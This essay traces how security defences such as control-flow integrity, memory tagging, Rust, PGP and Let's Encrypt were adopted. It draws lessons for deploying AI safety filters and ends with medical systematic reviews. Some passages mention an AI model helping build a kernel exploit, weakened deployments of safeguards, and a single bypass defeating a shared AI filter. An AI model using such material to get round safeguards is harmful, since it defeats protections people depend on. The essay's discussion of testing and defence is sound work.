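"SoK: Eternal War in Memory" concluded that defences with an overhead above roughly 10 per cent rarely gain wide use, and noted that some people in industry put the limit at 5 per cent. Its table is consistent with an even lower limit, since every defence in wide use had an average overhead of zero. But the figures are rough, because each defence's own developers measured them, using different programs and machines. Most of the defences with high overhead also had other problems.

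Compatibility was the main reason industry adopted some defences and left others unused. Szekeres and colleagues found that companies wanted a defence that worked without changes to a program's source code (the text programmers write). A protected program also had to run alongside unprotected libraries, the ready-made components that many programs share, and each library had to remain replaceable on its own. False alarms were unacceptable because they could crash a working program.

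The low-overhead defences met these conditions but left large gaps. A canary does not detect an attack that overwrites the return address without touching the memory before it. Randomisation fails if the attacker can make the program reveal where its parts are in memory. Browsers and document readers made this easier because they ran scripts that came with a web page or file, which an attacker could use to work out the addresses during the attack. Szekeres and colleagues list six attacks from 2011 and 2012 that got past both randomisation and the ban on running data as code.

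### Control-flow integrity and its weaker versions

*Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2005) had already described a stronger defence, in which software works out in advance which jumps a program can legitimately make. The software labels each permitted destination and adds a check before any jump whose destination the program determines as it runs. An attacker may still overwrite an address, but the program stops instead of jumping if the destination doesn't have the right label.

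The researchers examined well-known attacks by hand, including the Blaster and Slammer worms, which spread across the internet in 2003, and concluded that their method would have stopped nearly all of them. The method made their test programs take 16 per cent longer to run on average, and the increase ranged from 0 to 45 per cent.

Szekeres and colleagues considered this overhead fairly low and attributed the lack of adoption to compatibility problems. Abadi and colleagues had called their method compatible with existing software, and it could indeed protect a finished program without the source code. But a protected program might not work properly with unprotected libraries. The protection software must also examine a program together with all its libraries to determine exactly which jumps are legitimate, and those libraries often come from different companies and change at different times.

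Developers avoided this problem by making the checks less exact. Suppose a sorting routine should call only one of two comparison functions. A strict check permits only those two, while a loose check permits any function that some part of the program might call in this way. Developers can apply loose checks without analysing all the libraries together, but these checks give an attacker many more permitted destinations. The 2005 implementation already used loose checks for calls.

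Microsoft released its version of control-flow integrity, Control Flow Guard, with its Visual Studio 2015 programming tools, ten years after the original paper. *FineIBT* (2023) classifies it as coarse-grained and notes that it covers calls and jumps but not returns. At Google, Tice, Roeder and colleagues did similar work for GCC and LLVM, two widely used free compilers. They wrote in *Enforcing Forward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity in GCC & LLVM* (2014) that all earlier implementations had been research prototypes. One of these colleagues, Úlfar Erlingsson, had helped invent the method at Microsoft before moving to Google. The LLVM version has stricter checks than Microsoft's, but it requires the compiler to analyse the whole program when it joins the parts together.

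By then researchers had broken the weaker designs. Mashtizadeh, Bittau and colleagues (2014), in *Cryptographically Enforced Control Flow Integrity*, reported attacks against every known version of control flow integrity, and blamed the limits that developers had accepted to keep it practical. Their own version attached a cryptographic code to each stored address so that an attacker could not forge the address. With it, web servers and similar programs could handle 3 to 18 per cent fewer requests.

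A weak version of control-flow integrity may still be worth having if it makes attacks harder. But anyone who recorded only that companies had adopted the defence would have overestimated the protection. More recently, *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (2025) tested LLVM's version against four real vulnerabilities and found that it blocked two.

Many programmers also did not use control-flow integrity after compilers began to support it. Becker, Hollick and Classen (2024), in *SoK: On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice*, still described adoption as "lacking" and found a large gap between the best research and the systems people use. The 2025 guide attributes part of the problem to a lack of direction for developers. They have to decide which of several kinds of check, each suited to different flaws, will work with their program.

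### Moving the checks into the processor

Hardware offered a way to make strong checks faster. Budiu, Erlingsson and Abadi (2006) showed in *Architectural Support for Software-Based Protection* how modest processor changes could replace their software checks with single instructions. In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues left new hardware out of their comparison, calling it "unrealistic". In 2018, Apple began selling iPhones whose processors attach a cryptographic signature to certain addresses and check it before use. Intel also added control-flow checks to its processors.

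Apple then spent five years on a broader defence based on memory tagging, which it announced in September 2025 and describes in *Memory Integrity Enforcement*. Whenever a program asks for a piece of memory, the system gives that piece and the pointer to it the same secret tag. The processor compares the two tags each time the program uses the pointer. If an overflow reaches the next piece of memory, the tags differ and the program stops. The system also changes the tag when it reuses memory, so an old pointer no longer works.

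The processor design company Arm published a memory-tagging specification in 2019. Apple judged it too weak to stop attacks in real time. For example, the processor did not check access to untagged memory, and one setting reported errors only after a delay, which gave attackers time to act. Apple worked with Arm on a stronger version, published in 2022, and designed its chips and operating system around it.

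To limit the slowdown, Apple first uses software to keep different types of data apart, then tags only the smaller pieces of memory that this software can't protect well. The protection is always on and covers the kernel (the core of the operating system) and more than 70 processes. Apple describes the effect on speed as minimal but gives no figure.

The defence needs an A19 or M5 processor or later, so users get it only when they buy a new device. Google had already offered memory tagging on Android to high-risk users who opted in. Apple, a competitor, argues that Google's version is less effective because it is less closely integrated with the operating system.

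Apple's own attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025, and tried and failed to rebuild earlier real attacks to work on the new system. Apple promised to make attacks more expensive, not impossible. In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public attack on the kernel of a Mac with the new protection. Its small team had found the flaws on 25 April and had a working attack by 1 May, with help from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The attack changed data without redirecting the program. The attacker already had to be able to run software on the Mac, so the attack is not a full test of how well the system stops remote attacks on phones.

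CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, goes further than tagging. Each pointer carries the limits of the memory it may use and permissions such as whether it may write there, and the processor enforces both. CHERI researchers used the attack model of Szekeres and colleagues, according to Papers We Love, a community for readers of computer science papers. Arm built an experimental CHERI processor called Morello, but the design has not become standard in phones or PCs. The larger pointers take up more memory, and developers have to recompile their programs and sometimes change the code. Chip makers therefore have to invest before much software is ready, and software companies have little reason to do this work for chips that few customers own.

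### Writing new code in a safer language

Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Apple's Swift prevent most of these errors through rules and automatic checks. Szekeres and colleagues thought it unrealistic to rewrite the billions of lines of existing C and C++. Google has limited the rewriting needed to use Rust in Android, its phone operating system, by concentrating on new and actively developed code and leaving much of the old code in place.

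Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that such flaws made up less than 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70 per cent. The fall in the number matters more, because the percentage would also drop if other kinds of flaw became more common. Google used other defences over the same period, so Rust may not account for the whole decline.

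Vander Stoep also estimates that Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as Android's C and C++. Google had found one such flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 for C and C++. An estimate based on one flaw is very uncertain, and people have had less time to find problems in the newer code. But Rust would still look much safer if dozens more flaws turned up.

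Rust does not meet the 2013 condition that programmers should not have to change their source code, since they have to learn a different language. But Google's developers gained something besides security. Among medium and large changes, they had to undo about a quarter as many in Rust as in C++, and reviewers spent about 25 per cent less time on Rust changes. Google compared changes of similar size, made by groups of programmers that overlapped considerably. It did not assign the work at random, so teams may have chosen Rust for jobs that suited it. If Rust did produce these benefits, they help explain why programmers accepted it despite having to learn a new language. Human feedback spread through AI companies for a similar reason.

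### Who did the work of adoption

The companies that brought these defences into wide use controlled software or hardware that many other programs depended on. Microsoft had its compiler and Windows. Google had Android and enough engineers to improve compilers that other companies also used. Apple designs its own processors and operating systems, so it could change both together. An ordinary software company that wanted strict control-flow checks in 2005 would have had to build the tools itself, persuade its suppliers to cooperate and sell a slower product than its rivals sold.

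Platform owners often acted after serious attacks. The Blaster worm hit Windows in August 2003, and a year later Microsoft released a major security update that used the new processor setting to stop data from running as code. Apple designed its 2025 system mainly against commercial spyware, which can cost millions to develop and which governments have used against particular people. iTnews' *Apple adds "mercenary spyware" protection to new A19 chip* points to a recent case that exploited flaws in WhatsApp and Apple's software, but Apple had begun the work about five years earlier, so that case cannot have prompted it. Serious attacks give a company a reason to invest, but when a defence takes years to build, work has to start well before the attack that creates demand for it.

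Whoever controls a shared component can also turn a defence on by default. In 2013 most Linux distributions randomised the addresses of libraries but not those of the main program, because randomising both slowed 32-bit machines by about 10 per cent. As 64-bit processors became standard and the slowdown shrank, major distributions turned on full randomisation by default, so their users were protected without having to know about it.

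### Designing AI safety methods that companies can use

AI developers are also reluctant to rebuild some of their systems, such as the software that trains a model and the software that runs it for users. A safety method that works with these systems is more likely to be adopted than one that needs its own. For a downstream developer, the model is often like an unprotected library from another company. A firm that can only send requests and receive answers can't use a safeguard that reads the model's internal activations.

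*SoK: How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026) reviews AI security for services such as power, water and hospitals, and finds the same problem. Researchers usually assume they can repeat experiments offline, obtain suitable data and control the test conditions. An electricity company, however, may have to keep its equipment running constantly, test changes only during short maintenance periods and connect an AI system to decades-old machines. The AI supplier may not let the company inspect the model. A defence that requires full access to the model, many labelled examples or frequent retraining can therefore do well in published tests but be impossible to install.

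The review draws on 226 sources, which the team classified using its own judgement. It shows which obstacles recur in the literature, not how often each one stops a company from using a safeguard. Its examples also concern organisations that use AI, whereas frontier developers can inspect and retrain their own models, though they still have to keep their services running while they add a safeguard.

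Researchers should measure how much a defence slows a system on the kind of work people use it for. Szekeres and colleagues complained that some security researchers made the slowdown look small by testing defences on programs that spend much of their time waiting for a disk or network. An AI researcher could make the same mistake by timing a filter on short questions when customers send the model long documents or let it work for hours. The worst slowdown matters as well as the average, because it may fall mostly on the customers who use the system most.

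False alarms can be the biggest drawback of a security defence. Suppose a company receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its filter catches all 100 but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Staff would get about 10,100 alerts, and about 99 per cent of them would be false. Readers would miss this problem if a paper reported only the filter's success on a test set with equal numbers of safe and dangerous requests. Thapa and colleagues recommend measuring the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it, including the time people need to check an alert and decide what to do. A fast detector with many false alarms could score badly on this measure.

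A method that is too slow or needs too much computing in its first version may become practical later. Some address checks that were slow in software became practical once processors supported them, and the computing needed for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers fell sharply within a year. Researchers can help by identifying which part of a method slows the system or uses computing the most, and whether the developer could restrict that part to the riskiest requests, much as Apple tags only the memory that its less demanding software defences can't protect.

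It is also worth looking for a component that many AI companies already share, such as a widely used library for running models, a cloud service or the interface through which a frontier developer sells access to its model. A safeguard built into one of these and turned on by default would protect the customers of small firms that have no safety staff. Persuading the people who maintain the component may matter more than persuading many individual companies, and Erlingsson's move from Microsoft to Google suggests that it helps if an inventor joins them.

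A shared component can also spread a failure. Thapa and colleagues warn that a single compromised model or update could affect many organisations that appear independent. If these organisations all rely on the same filter, an attack that bypasses it will work against all of them. The filter's maintainers would need to be able to update it quickly, and companies with more dangerous uses would need further protections that do not fail in the same way.

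Companies may also adopt a cheaper version of a safeguard than the one researchers tested. They might screen only some requests, use a smaller model for the filter or raise the alert threshold to avoid annoying customers. Each change may be reasonable, but the original results no longer show how well the safeguard works. Independent attackers should test the version the company runs, and retest it whenever the company changes it or better attack tools appear.

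## Making a protection usable by the people who must apply it

Most defences against memory corruption work without any action by the user. Many other protections work only if someone applies them correctly, and that person is usually trying to do something else. Researchers in usable security study the mistakes people make with these protections and how better design could prevent those mistakes.

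### An encryption program that most people could not use

PGP is a program that encrypts email so that only the intended recipient can read it. Its cryptography was strong, and its makers advertised the buttons and icons in version 5.0 as suitable for novices. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested this claim with twelve experienced email users. None of them could explain how the program's two kinds of key differed.

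Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted email. Participants had manuals and 90 minutes to complete the task. The tester posed as the colleagues, answered questions and complained when a message arrived unreadable.

Only four of the twelve participants managed to send the whole team a correctly encrypted message, and two of those needed fairly explicit hints. Three sent the secret unencrypted while exploring the program. Two noticed at once, but the third seemed to believe that PGP had encrypted the message automatically, and he never worked out how to encrypt anything.

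Most of the others misunderstood the keys. In PGP each person has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which unlocks it. To write to a colleague, you need the colleague's public key. Seven participants used only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read the messages. Another created new keys for all five colleagues, who could not read his message either.

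Whitten and Tygar blamed the design for some of this. PGP's icons showed ordinary keys and padlocks, which wrongly suggested that the same key both locks and unlocks a message. They also argued that security software must meet a stricter standard of usability than other software. People open an email program to send email, so they put off learning about encryption. A wrong setting may look just like a right one. Trial and error is a good way to learn a word processor, but it is dangerous when one mistake can permanently reveal a secret.

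Twelve people are too few to give a precise failure rate, and the tester's hints may have lowered the rate below what it would be in real use. But the problem persisted after version 5.0. In 2015 researchers at Brigham Young University asked ten pairs of people to exchange messages with Mailvelope, a newer PGP program that works inside webmail. Only one pair succeeded, according to SC Magazine's *Modern PGP is unusable according to academic study*.

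Developers had heard about the problem. Wheeler (1999) summarised the results in *PGP User Interface work at CMU*, a message for people working on free PGP-compatible software, the day after Whitten presented them. The message was on a developers' mailing list within four days.

### Software that handles the keys

Messaging apps solved the problem by taking the task away from the user. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for its more than one billion users, so that only the sender's and recipient's devices could decrypt a message. The app creates the keys and fetches other people's public keys from the company's server, so users don't have to know that keys exist.

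In return, users have to trust the company to supply the right keys. They can check the keys by comparing a code with the other person, but probably few do. In the PGP test, only three of the eight people who obtained their colleagues' keys wondered whether the keys were genuine. Unlike PGP's makers, WhatsApp also had the advantage of controlling the software at both ends of every conversation.

Websites presented a similar problem, but the people who had to act were the site operators. HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. To use it, a site needs a certificate, a signed digital document confirming that an encryption key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities check who controls the site and sign the certificate.

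*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate. Administrators often took more than an hour to install one, and had to repeat the work every year or so. A 2013 study had found that only 45 per cent of certificates were correctly configured. By 2015 encryption slowed sites down very little, so most of the remaining burden was the price of certificates and the work of managing them.

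Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, issues free certificates automatically. Software on the web server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge that only someone in control of the site can meet, usually by putting specified information at an address on the site. Let's Encrypt checks the response and issues the certificate, which the server's software can then install and later renew. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage people to automate renewal.

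The same method became an internet standard, so other organisations could build it into web servers and hosting services. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates, and that May it had 13 full-time staff. The number of websites it served rose from 492 million to 762 million in a year, according to the annual report of the non-profit that runs it (ISRG, 2025).

Encrypted traffic grew quickly over the same period. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30 to 45 per cent of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015, and 95 to 99 per cent by about 2020. The share has hardly changed since. ISRG's *10 years* (2025) gives lower figures for Firefox users worldwide, from below 30 per cent to around 80 per cent.

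Free certificates cannot explain the whole rise. People spend much of their time on large sites, whose owners could easily afford $178. By 2019 more than a third of the million most popular sites used Let's Encrypt, but it ranked only fourth among certificate authorities by number of connections in a sample of Firefox users. Let's Encrypt probably made the most difference to small sites, for which the price and the work mattered more.

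Automation can also repeat a mistake on a large scale. In 2018 the security researcher Franz Rosén found that one of Let's Encrypt's challenges for proving control of a domain was unsafe on servers shared by several customers, because it relied on hosting companies to stop customers from uploading certificates for domains they did not own. Let's Encrypt disabled that challenge immediately and later replaced it.

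### Warnings that work without being understood

Sometimes software cannot safely decide for the user. A browser may find a faulty certificate because an attacker is intercepting the connection or because a harmless site has let its certificate expire. Browsers therefore show a warning and let people choose whether to continue.

Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in 2013. Chrome users clicked through 70 per cent of warnings about faulty certificates, while Firefox users clicked through about a third. The browsers differed in both design and users, so this comparison could not show how much the design mattered. In a field experiment published in 2015, Felt and colleagues at Google tested a new warning that used simpler text and made the safe choice the most prominent button. Most users still did not understand the threat, but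 the share who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, and Google adopted the design.

Frequent warnings teach people to ignore them. Google first tested Chrome's warning for sites with no HTTPS on a small percentage of users. Thompson and colleagues report that the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95 per cent saw fewer than three. The number stayed low because Chrome did not repeat the warning for sites a person visited regularly, or show it for private addresses such as those of home routers.

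Google had offered this protection as an optional setting since 2022. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced in October that the setting was now on by default for everyone.

Such warnings also put pressure on site owners, who do not want to frighten visitors away. Google uses that pressure openly in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning for any site whose certificate depends on a type of certificate authority key that Google wants the web to abandon. Owners can avoid the warning by getting a new certificate before then.

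### Programmers make similar mistakes

Programmers, like ordinary email users, make mistakes with cryptography. In an earlier study of more than 11,000 Android apps that used cryptography, nearly 90 per cent contained at least one of six common errors. In 2017 Acar, Backes and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, to find out how much the programming interface contributed to such errors. An interface is the set of commands through which a programmer uses a library.

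The researchers assigned 256 Python programmers, mostly at random, to one of five cryptographic libraries. The designers of three libraries had tried to make them easy to use, mainly by giving programmers fewer choices to get wrong. Participants wrote code for an imaginary app for sending sensitive reports from dangerous places. The table gives results for the simpler tasks, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. Odds are successes divided by failures, and each figure is relative to PyCrypto, the most popular library.

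| Library | Designed for ease of use? | Odds that the code worked | Odds that working code was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | No | 0.3 | 2.2 (may be chance) |
| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.7 (may be chance) | 19 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.6 (may be chance) | 11 |
| Keyczar | Yes | 0.1 | 25 |

The simpler libraries led to much safer code. But Keyczar, which had the best security result, was so hard to use that few participants got it to work. Its commands were simple, but its documentation was poor and had few helpful examples. PyCrypto was more complicated but better documented, and participants rated it more usable. Across all the libraries, the odds that a solution worked were about three times as high when a participant had pasted in code.

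Keyczar's security result is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes from the few people who got their code to work, and they may have been unusually careful or skilled. Across the whole experiment, 1,571 people agreed to take part but only 256 gave complete, usable results, so the experiment probably underestimates how often programmers give up.

The results for cryptography.io show how much the default matters. This library has a simple layer of ready-made "recipes" and a lower layer, labelled hazardous, for everything else. The tasks in the table needed only the recipes. For tasks with separate public and private keys, programmers had to use the lower layer, and the library lost nearly all of its security advantage over PyCrypto.

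In about 20 per cent of the working solutions, the programmer believed that insecure code was secure. Programmers with more Python experience did not write noticeably more secure code. According to the security blog Shostack + Friends, usability testing revealed serious problems even in libraries whose designers had thought about usability.

### What defaults can and cannot do

Protections generally work more reliably when people get them without asking. Acar and colleagues cite a comparison of web applications in which automatic protections improved security, but programmers easily forgot the ones they had to add by hand.

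But a default has to suit nearly everyone who gets it. Whitten and Tygar pointed out that software can encrypt a connection automatically, but a person has to specify which files to share and with whom. Similarly, an AI company could supply a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon, but the company could not know which customer records a bank's chatbot may reveal to which employee. The bank has to decide that, and it needs a tool that makes the decision easy to express and check.

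Some people don't adopt a protection even when it is easy to use. Thompson and colleagues found that many of the organisations behind the remaining unencrypted traffic could switch to encryption without much difficulty, but had never given it any attention. Many used unencrypted pages only to send visitors on to encrypted ones, so they saw no problem. Better software would not have helped them, and Google contacted the largest ones directly. Private addresses, by contrast, still need a technical solution, because many home networks use the same address, such as 192.168.0.1, and no authority can certify who owns it.

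### Developers who build on other companies' models

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) looked for similar problems in AI. They interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models, surveyed 86 more and classified 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They focused on immediate failures, such as false or offensive output, leaks of private data and misuse.

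The developers were well aware of the risks. In the survey, at least 78 per cent rated each type of failure as very or extremely important. Their precautions were less consistent. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees tested for failures, but some just tried a few questions and read the answers. Only five described studying information about a model's risks before using it. Some relied on the supplier's reputation, including one who said of choosing a model from Meta, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

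Irresponsible or unintended use, including excessive trust in a model's answers, played a part in 31 per cent of the incidents, but survey respondents gave it the lowest average importance of any risk, which suggests that they underestimated it.

Gao and colleagues conclude that a "knowledge transfer gap" separates AI researchers and regulators from downstream developers. Methods exist for testing and reducing many failures, but developers struggle to keep up with them. In their survey, 86 per cent of respondents agreed that gaps in their technical knowledge were a challenge. Poor documentation of models and datasets and a shortage of staff tied for the highest average score.

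The 86 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because respondents agreed with almost every challenge on the list. Between 83 and 87 per cent also agreed that issues such as opaque models, missing benchmarks and poor monitoring tools were problems, and only three of the 16 interviewees had brought up the knowledge gap themselves. The answers are self-reports, and 2.55 per cent of the developers contacted through the model-sharing site Hugging Face agreed to an interview. The study also gives little evidence on whether better knowledge would have prevented the incidents. In one example, a company let software dismiss employees without human review, which may have been a management decision that no engineer could have changed.

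In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), report that safety tools lack common standards, duplicate each other and often do not work together. This is another obstacle because developers then spend more time, and so more money, on adding safeguards. The problem is worst for people who use models with public weights, because companies that sell access to closed models usually build in some filters.

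Even comparing tools can be difficult. François and colleagues note that some commercial services do not return the probability scores developers need to calculate standard measures of accuracy. A shared format for a filter's inputs and results would let a company switch filters without rebuilding its product, much as the certificate standard let many web servers use Let's Encrypt.

The proceedings do not estimate how large a problem the lack of standards is, and part of their diagnosis comes from an industry group, the AI Alliance. The organisers had also campaigned for open AI before the meeting. But their complaint about missing standards is plausible, and it is consistent with what Gao's interviewees said about having to build their own tests.

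### Follow-on work for a safety method

A research team that wants others to use its safety method could do three more things after the original experiments. Suppose the method is a filter that a small company can add to its chatbot.

The team should supply the filter with a default configuration that works as soon as an engineer installs it. That means choosing the alert threshold, screening both requests and replies, and deciding what happens if the filter crashes. The documentation should include a complete working example for each common use, and state how many attacks the filter catches and how many false alarms it raises at the default settings. Users should be able to change the settings, but the riskier options should be harder to reach and clearly labelled.

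The team could ask a dozen engineers from different companies, none of whom helped build the filter, to build a customer service chatbot with it using only the public documentation. A comparison group would do the same job with whatever safeguard they normally use. Whitten and Tygar's reasoning implies that some engineers should be given the job with no mention of safety, to test whether they would think of adding protection at all. Someone should then attack the finished chatbots, because an engineer can install a filter without seeing an error message and still leave the chatbot unprotected.

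A test with twelve engineers is enough to find common mistakes. If 20 per cent of engineers would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of the twelve makes it is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 per cent. For a mistake that only 5 per cent would make, the chance is 46 per cent, so the test will miss many rarer mistakes.

For each error an engineer makes during the test, the team should write down what the engineer did, what they thought they had done, and whether the software showed that anything was wrong. An engineer might, for example, screen what users type but not the documents they upload. The team should pay the most attention to errors that leave people wrongly confident that the protection works, since nobody will go back to fix them. The record should also include everyone who gave up and where they stopped. The team can then change the design and test it again with new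 people.

### Why this work earns little credit

Researchers build careers mainly on papers with new ideas or results, and a better default or a clearer set of examples is rarely either. The testing is also expensive. Acar and colleagues sent more than 52,000 invitations to recruit 256 participants. The results then go out of date when the software changes. Companies do some of this testing themselves but, as Whitten and Tygar noted, are reluctant to publish the flaws they find in their own products.

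Papers that expose a usability problem can earn recognition. *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* became so well known that the researchers who tested Mailvelope adapted its title 16 years later. People who fix such problems have a harder time getting credit, partly because users stop noticing a protection that works. ISRG describes going unnoticed as a risk for Let's Encrypt, which depends on donors and sponsors but tries to let website owners think about certificates as little as possible.

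Let's Encrypt eventually brought its founders academic recognition. Researchers have cited their 2019 paper hundreds of times, and the project has won several awards. But the paper appeared seven years after work on the project began, which is longer than most doctoral students or researchers on short contracts can wait.

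## Writing reviews and guidelines for practitioners

An engineer who wants to protect a chatbot may find a dozen easy-to-install filters and hundreds of papers about how well they work, but few engineers have time to read the papers. Doctors have the same problem, so specialists in medicine gather all the studies on a question, judge how reliable they are and turn the findings into advice.

### How a systematic review is made

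A systematic review is an attempt to find every study that bears on a specific question and to judge them all by rules fixed in advance. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024), in *Starting a review*, describe how Cochrane teams do this:

1. They define the question: which patients, which treatment, what to compare it with and which outcomes matter.
2. They publish a protocol, a plan for the search and analysis, so that they can't quietly change the rules to get the answer they expected.
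3. They search widely, sometimes including unpublished work, because disappointing results are less likely to appear in journals.
4. At least two people independently choose the studies and extract the data.
5. They appraise each study for bias, for instance by checking how researchers decided which patients got the treatment.
6. If the studies are similar enough, they pool the results. This step is called meta-analysis.

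In its simplest form, pooling is a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more:

*pooled effect = sum of (effect ÷ SE²) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ SE²)*

The standard error (SE) measures how far chance is likely to have shifted a study's result. Suppose four equally precise trials each find that a drug saves 3 lives per 100 patients, give or take 4. No single trial rules out the possibility that the drug is useless, but the pooled result of 3 lives, give or take 2, does. Pooling reduces only the errors due to chance, so if all four trials share a flaw, the pooled result will be wrong despite its precision.

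### From evidence to recommendation

More than 100 organisations endorse GRADE, a system for turning such results into advice, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* Reviewers first rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without intervening, starts at low. Reviewers can lower the rating for any of five reasons. The right-hand column of the table shows how each might apply to tests of an AI filter.

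| Reason to lower certainty | Example in medicine | Possible equivalent for an AI filter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Doctors knew which patients got the drug | The filter's inventors chose the attacks |
| Imprecision | Too few deaths to distinguish a large benefit from none | Too few attacks to estimate the failure rate |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree | The filter works with one model but not another |
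| Indirectness | Patients were younger than those who will get the drug | Testers typed short questions, but customers upload long documents |
| Publication bias | Disappointing trials went unpublished | Companies released only their good results |

Less often, they raise the rating, for example because the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

The second step is the recommendation. A strong recommendation means that nearly everyone who understood the evidence would make the same choice. A weak one, also called conditional, means that informed people would differ, so doctor and patient need to discuss it. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that whether a recommendation is strong or weak depends mainly on the balance of benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence and what patients value. Cost and feasibility matter more in decisions for a whole population. Panels should generally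 make strong recommendations only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate.

GRADE ratings still depend on judgement, and two careful people can rate the same evidence differently. But GRADE requires them to give their reasons, so a reader can see where they disagree.

### Who writes the guidelines

Medical societies, the World Health Organization and national bodies such as Britain's NICE write most of the influential guidelines. The people who know a treatment best have often taken money from its maker or built a career on it. The American College of Physicians' *Guidelines International Network issues principles for managing conflicts of interest* (2015) describes how a worldwide network of guideline writers wants to handle such conflicts. Experts with a conflict may join the discussion, but nobody with a direct financial interest should help decide what to recommend or how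 strongly. If a panel's chair has an unavoidable conflict, a co-chair without one should lead.

Organisations that produce clinical guidelines often break their own rules on conflicts of interest. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 41 organisations that required most committee members to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had published a guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to companies.

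It is less clear how much harm this does. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a review in which conflicts of interest made a favourable recommendation 26 per cent more likely, but the margin of error ran from 7 per cent less likely to 69 per cent more likely.

An AI guideline would have the same difficulty, because AI companies employ many of the people who have run a large safety filter. Letting these employees advise but not vote seems a reasonable compromise there too.

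### Heart attacks and out-of-date textbooks

In 1992 Elliott Antman, Thomas Chalmers and colleagues compared 30 years of expert advice on heart attacks, taken from textbooks and review articles, with the trial evidence available when it was written. They used cumulative meta-analysis, pooling the results again each time a new trial appeared, to find when the evidence for a treatment first became convincing.

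After pooled trials could have shown that clot-dissolving drugs worked, it took 13 years for more than half of the experts to recommend them, according to Drummond Rennie and Iain Chalmers in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*. For drugs such as aspirin that stop clots forming, the delay was 10 years. Morris and colleagues give a shorter delay of six years for clot-dissolving drugs, but they count from a review of the evidence to a standard recommendation.

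A companion paper, Lau, Antman and colleagues' *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (1992), examined trials of the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients together showed a statistically significant fall in deaths, with an odds ratio of 0.74. At that ratio, if 19 per cent of untreated patients died, about 15 per cent of treated patients would die. Researchers then ran 25 more trials with 34,542 patients, which hardly changed the estimate.

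The same approach revealed the opposite error with lidocaine. Doctors gave it to prevent ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that can kill. In 14 randomised trials with 9,155 patients, it lowered the odds of fibrillation by about a third. But the odds of death were about a third higher, although this could have been due to chance. Antman and colleagues found a significant increase in deaths for the wider class of drugs that includes lidocaine. Doctors who judged lidocaine by its effect on heart rhythm had some reason to think it worked, but they needed to look at deaths. Its preventive use later fell, presumably because of the pooled results and a 1990 American guideline, according to *Prophylactic lidocaine use in acute myocardial infarction*.

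These findings helped make the case for Cochrane, which was founded in 1993. Iain Chalmers told a House of Lords committee that the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still called the benefits of clot-dissolving drugs unproven five years after a systematic review had shown them. *The Sunday Times* put the story on its front page.

The streptokinase story may be too simple, however. Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, point out that anyone who keeps retesting data as they accumulate will eventually get a positive result by chance. With ten evenly spaced tests, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, a useless drug has about a 19 per cent chance of passing at least one. After correcting for this and for differences between the trials, they found the evidence became conclusive only in 1985.

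Boesen and Gluud also doubt that anyone should have pooled the early trials. Some compared streptokinase with another drug, others with glucose or nothing, and many had serious risks of bias. They think the two huge trials of the 1980s, GISSI and ISIS-2, were justified. Boesen and Gluud work at the unit that developed their statistical method. They did not register a protocol, which they acknowledge as a weakness.

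If they are right, most of the famous delay disappears. The typical expert changed their mind about the treatment 13 years after 1973, in about 1986, when GISSI, the first really large trial, published its results. It is harder to defend the fourteen reviews that still left the treatment out or called it experimental seven years after the pooled trials had firmly established that it reduced deaths by about 20 per cent.

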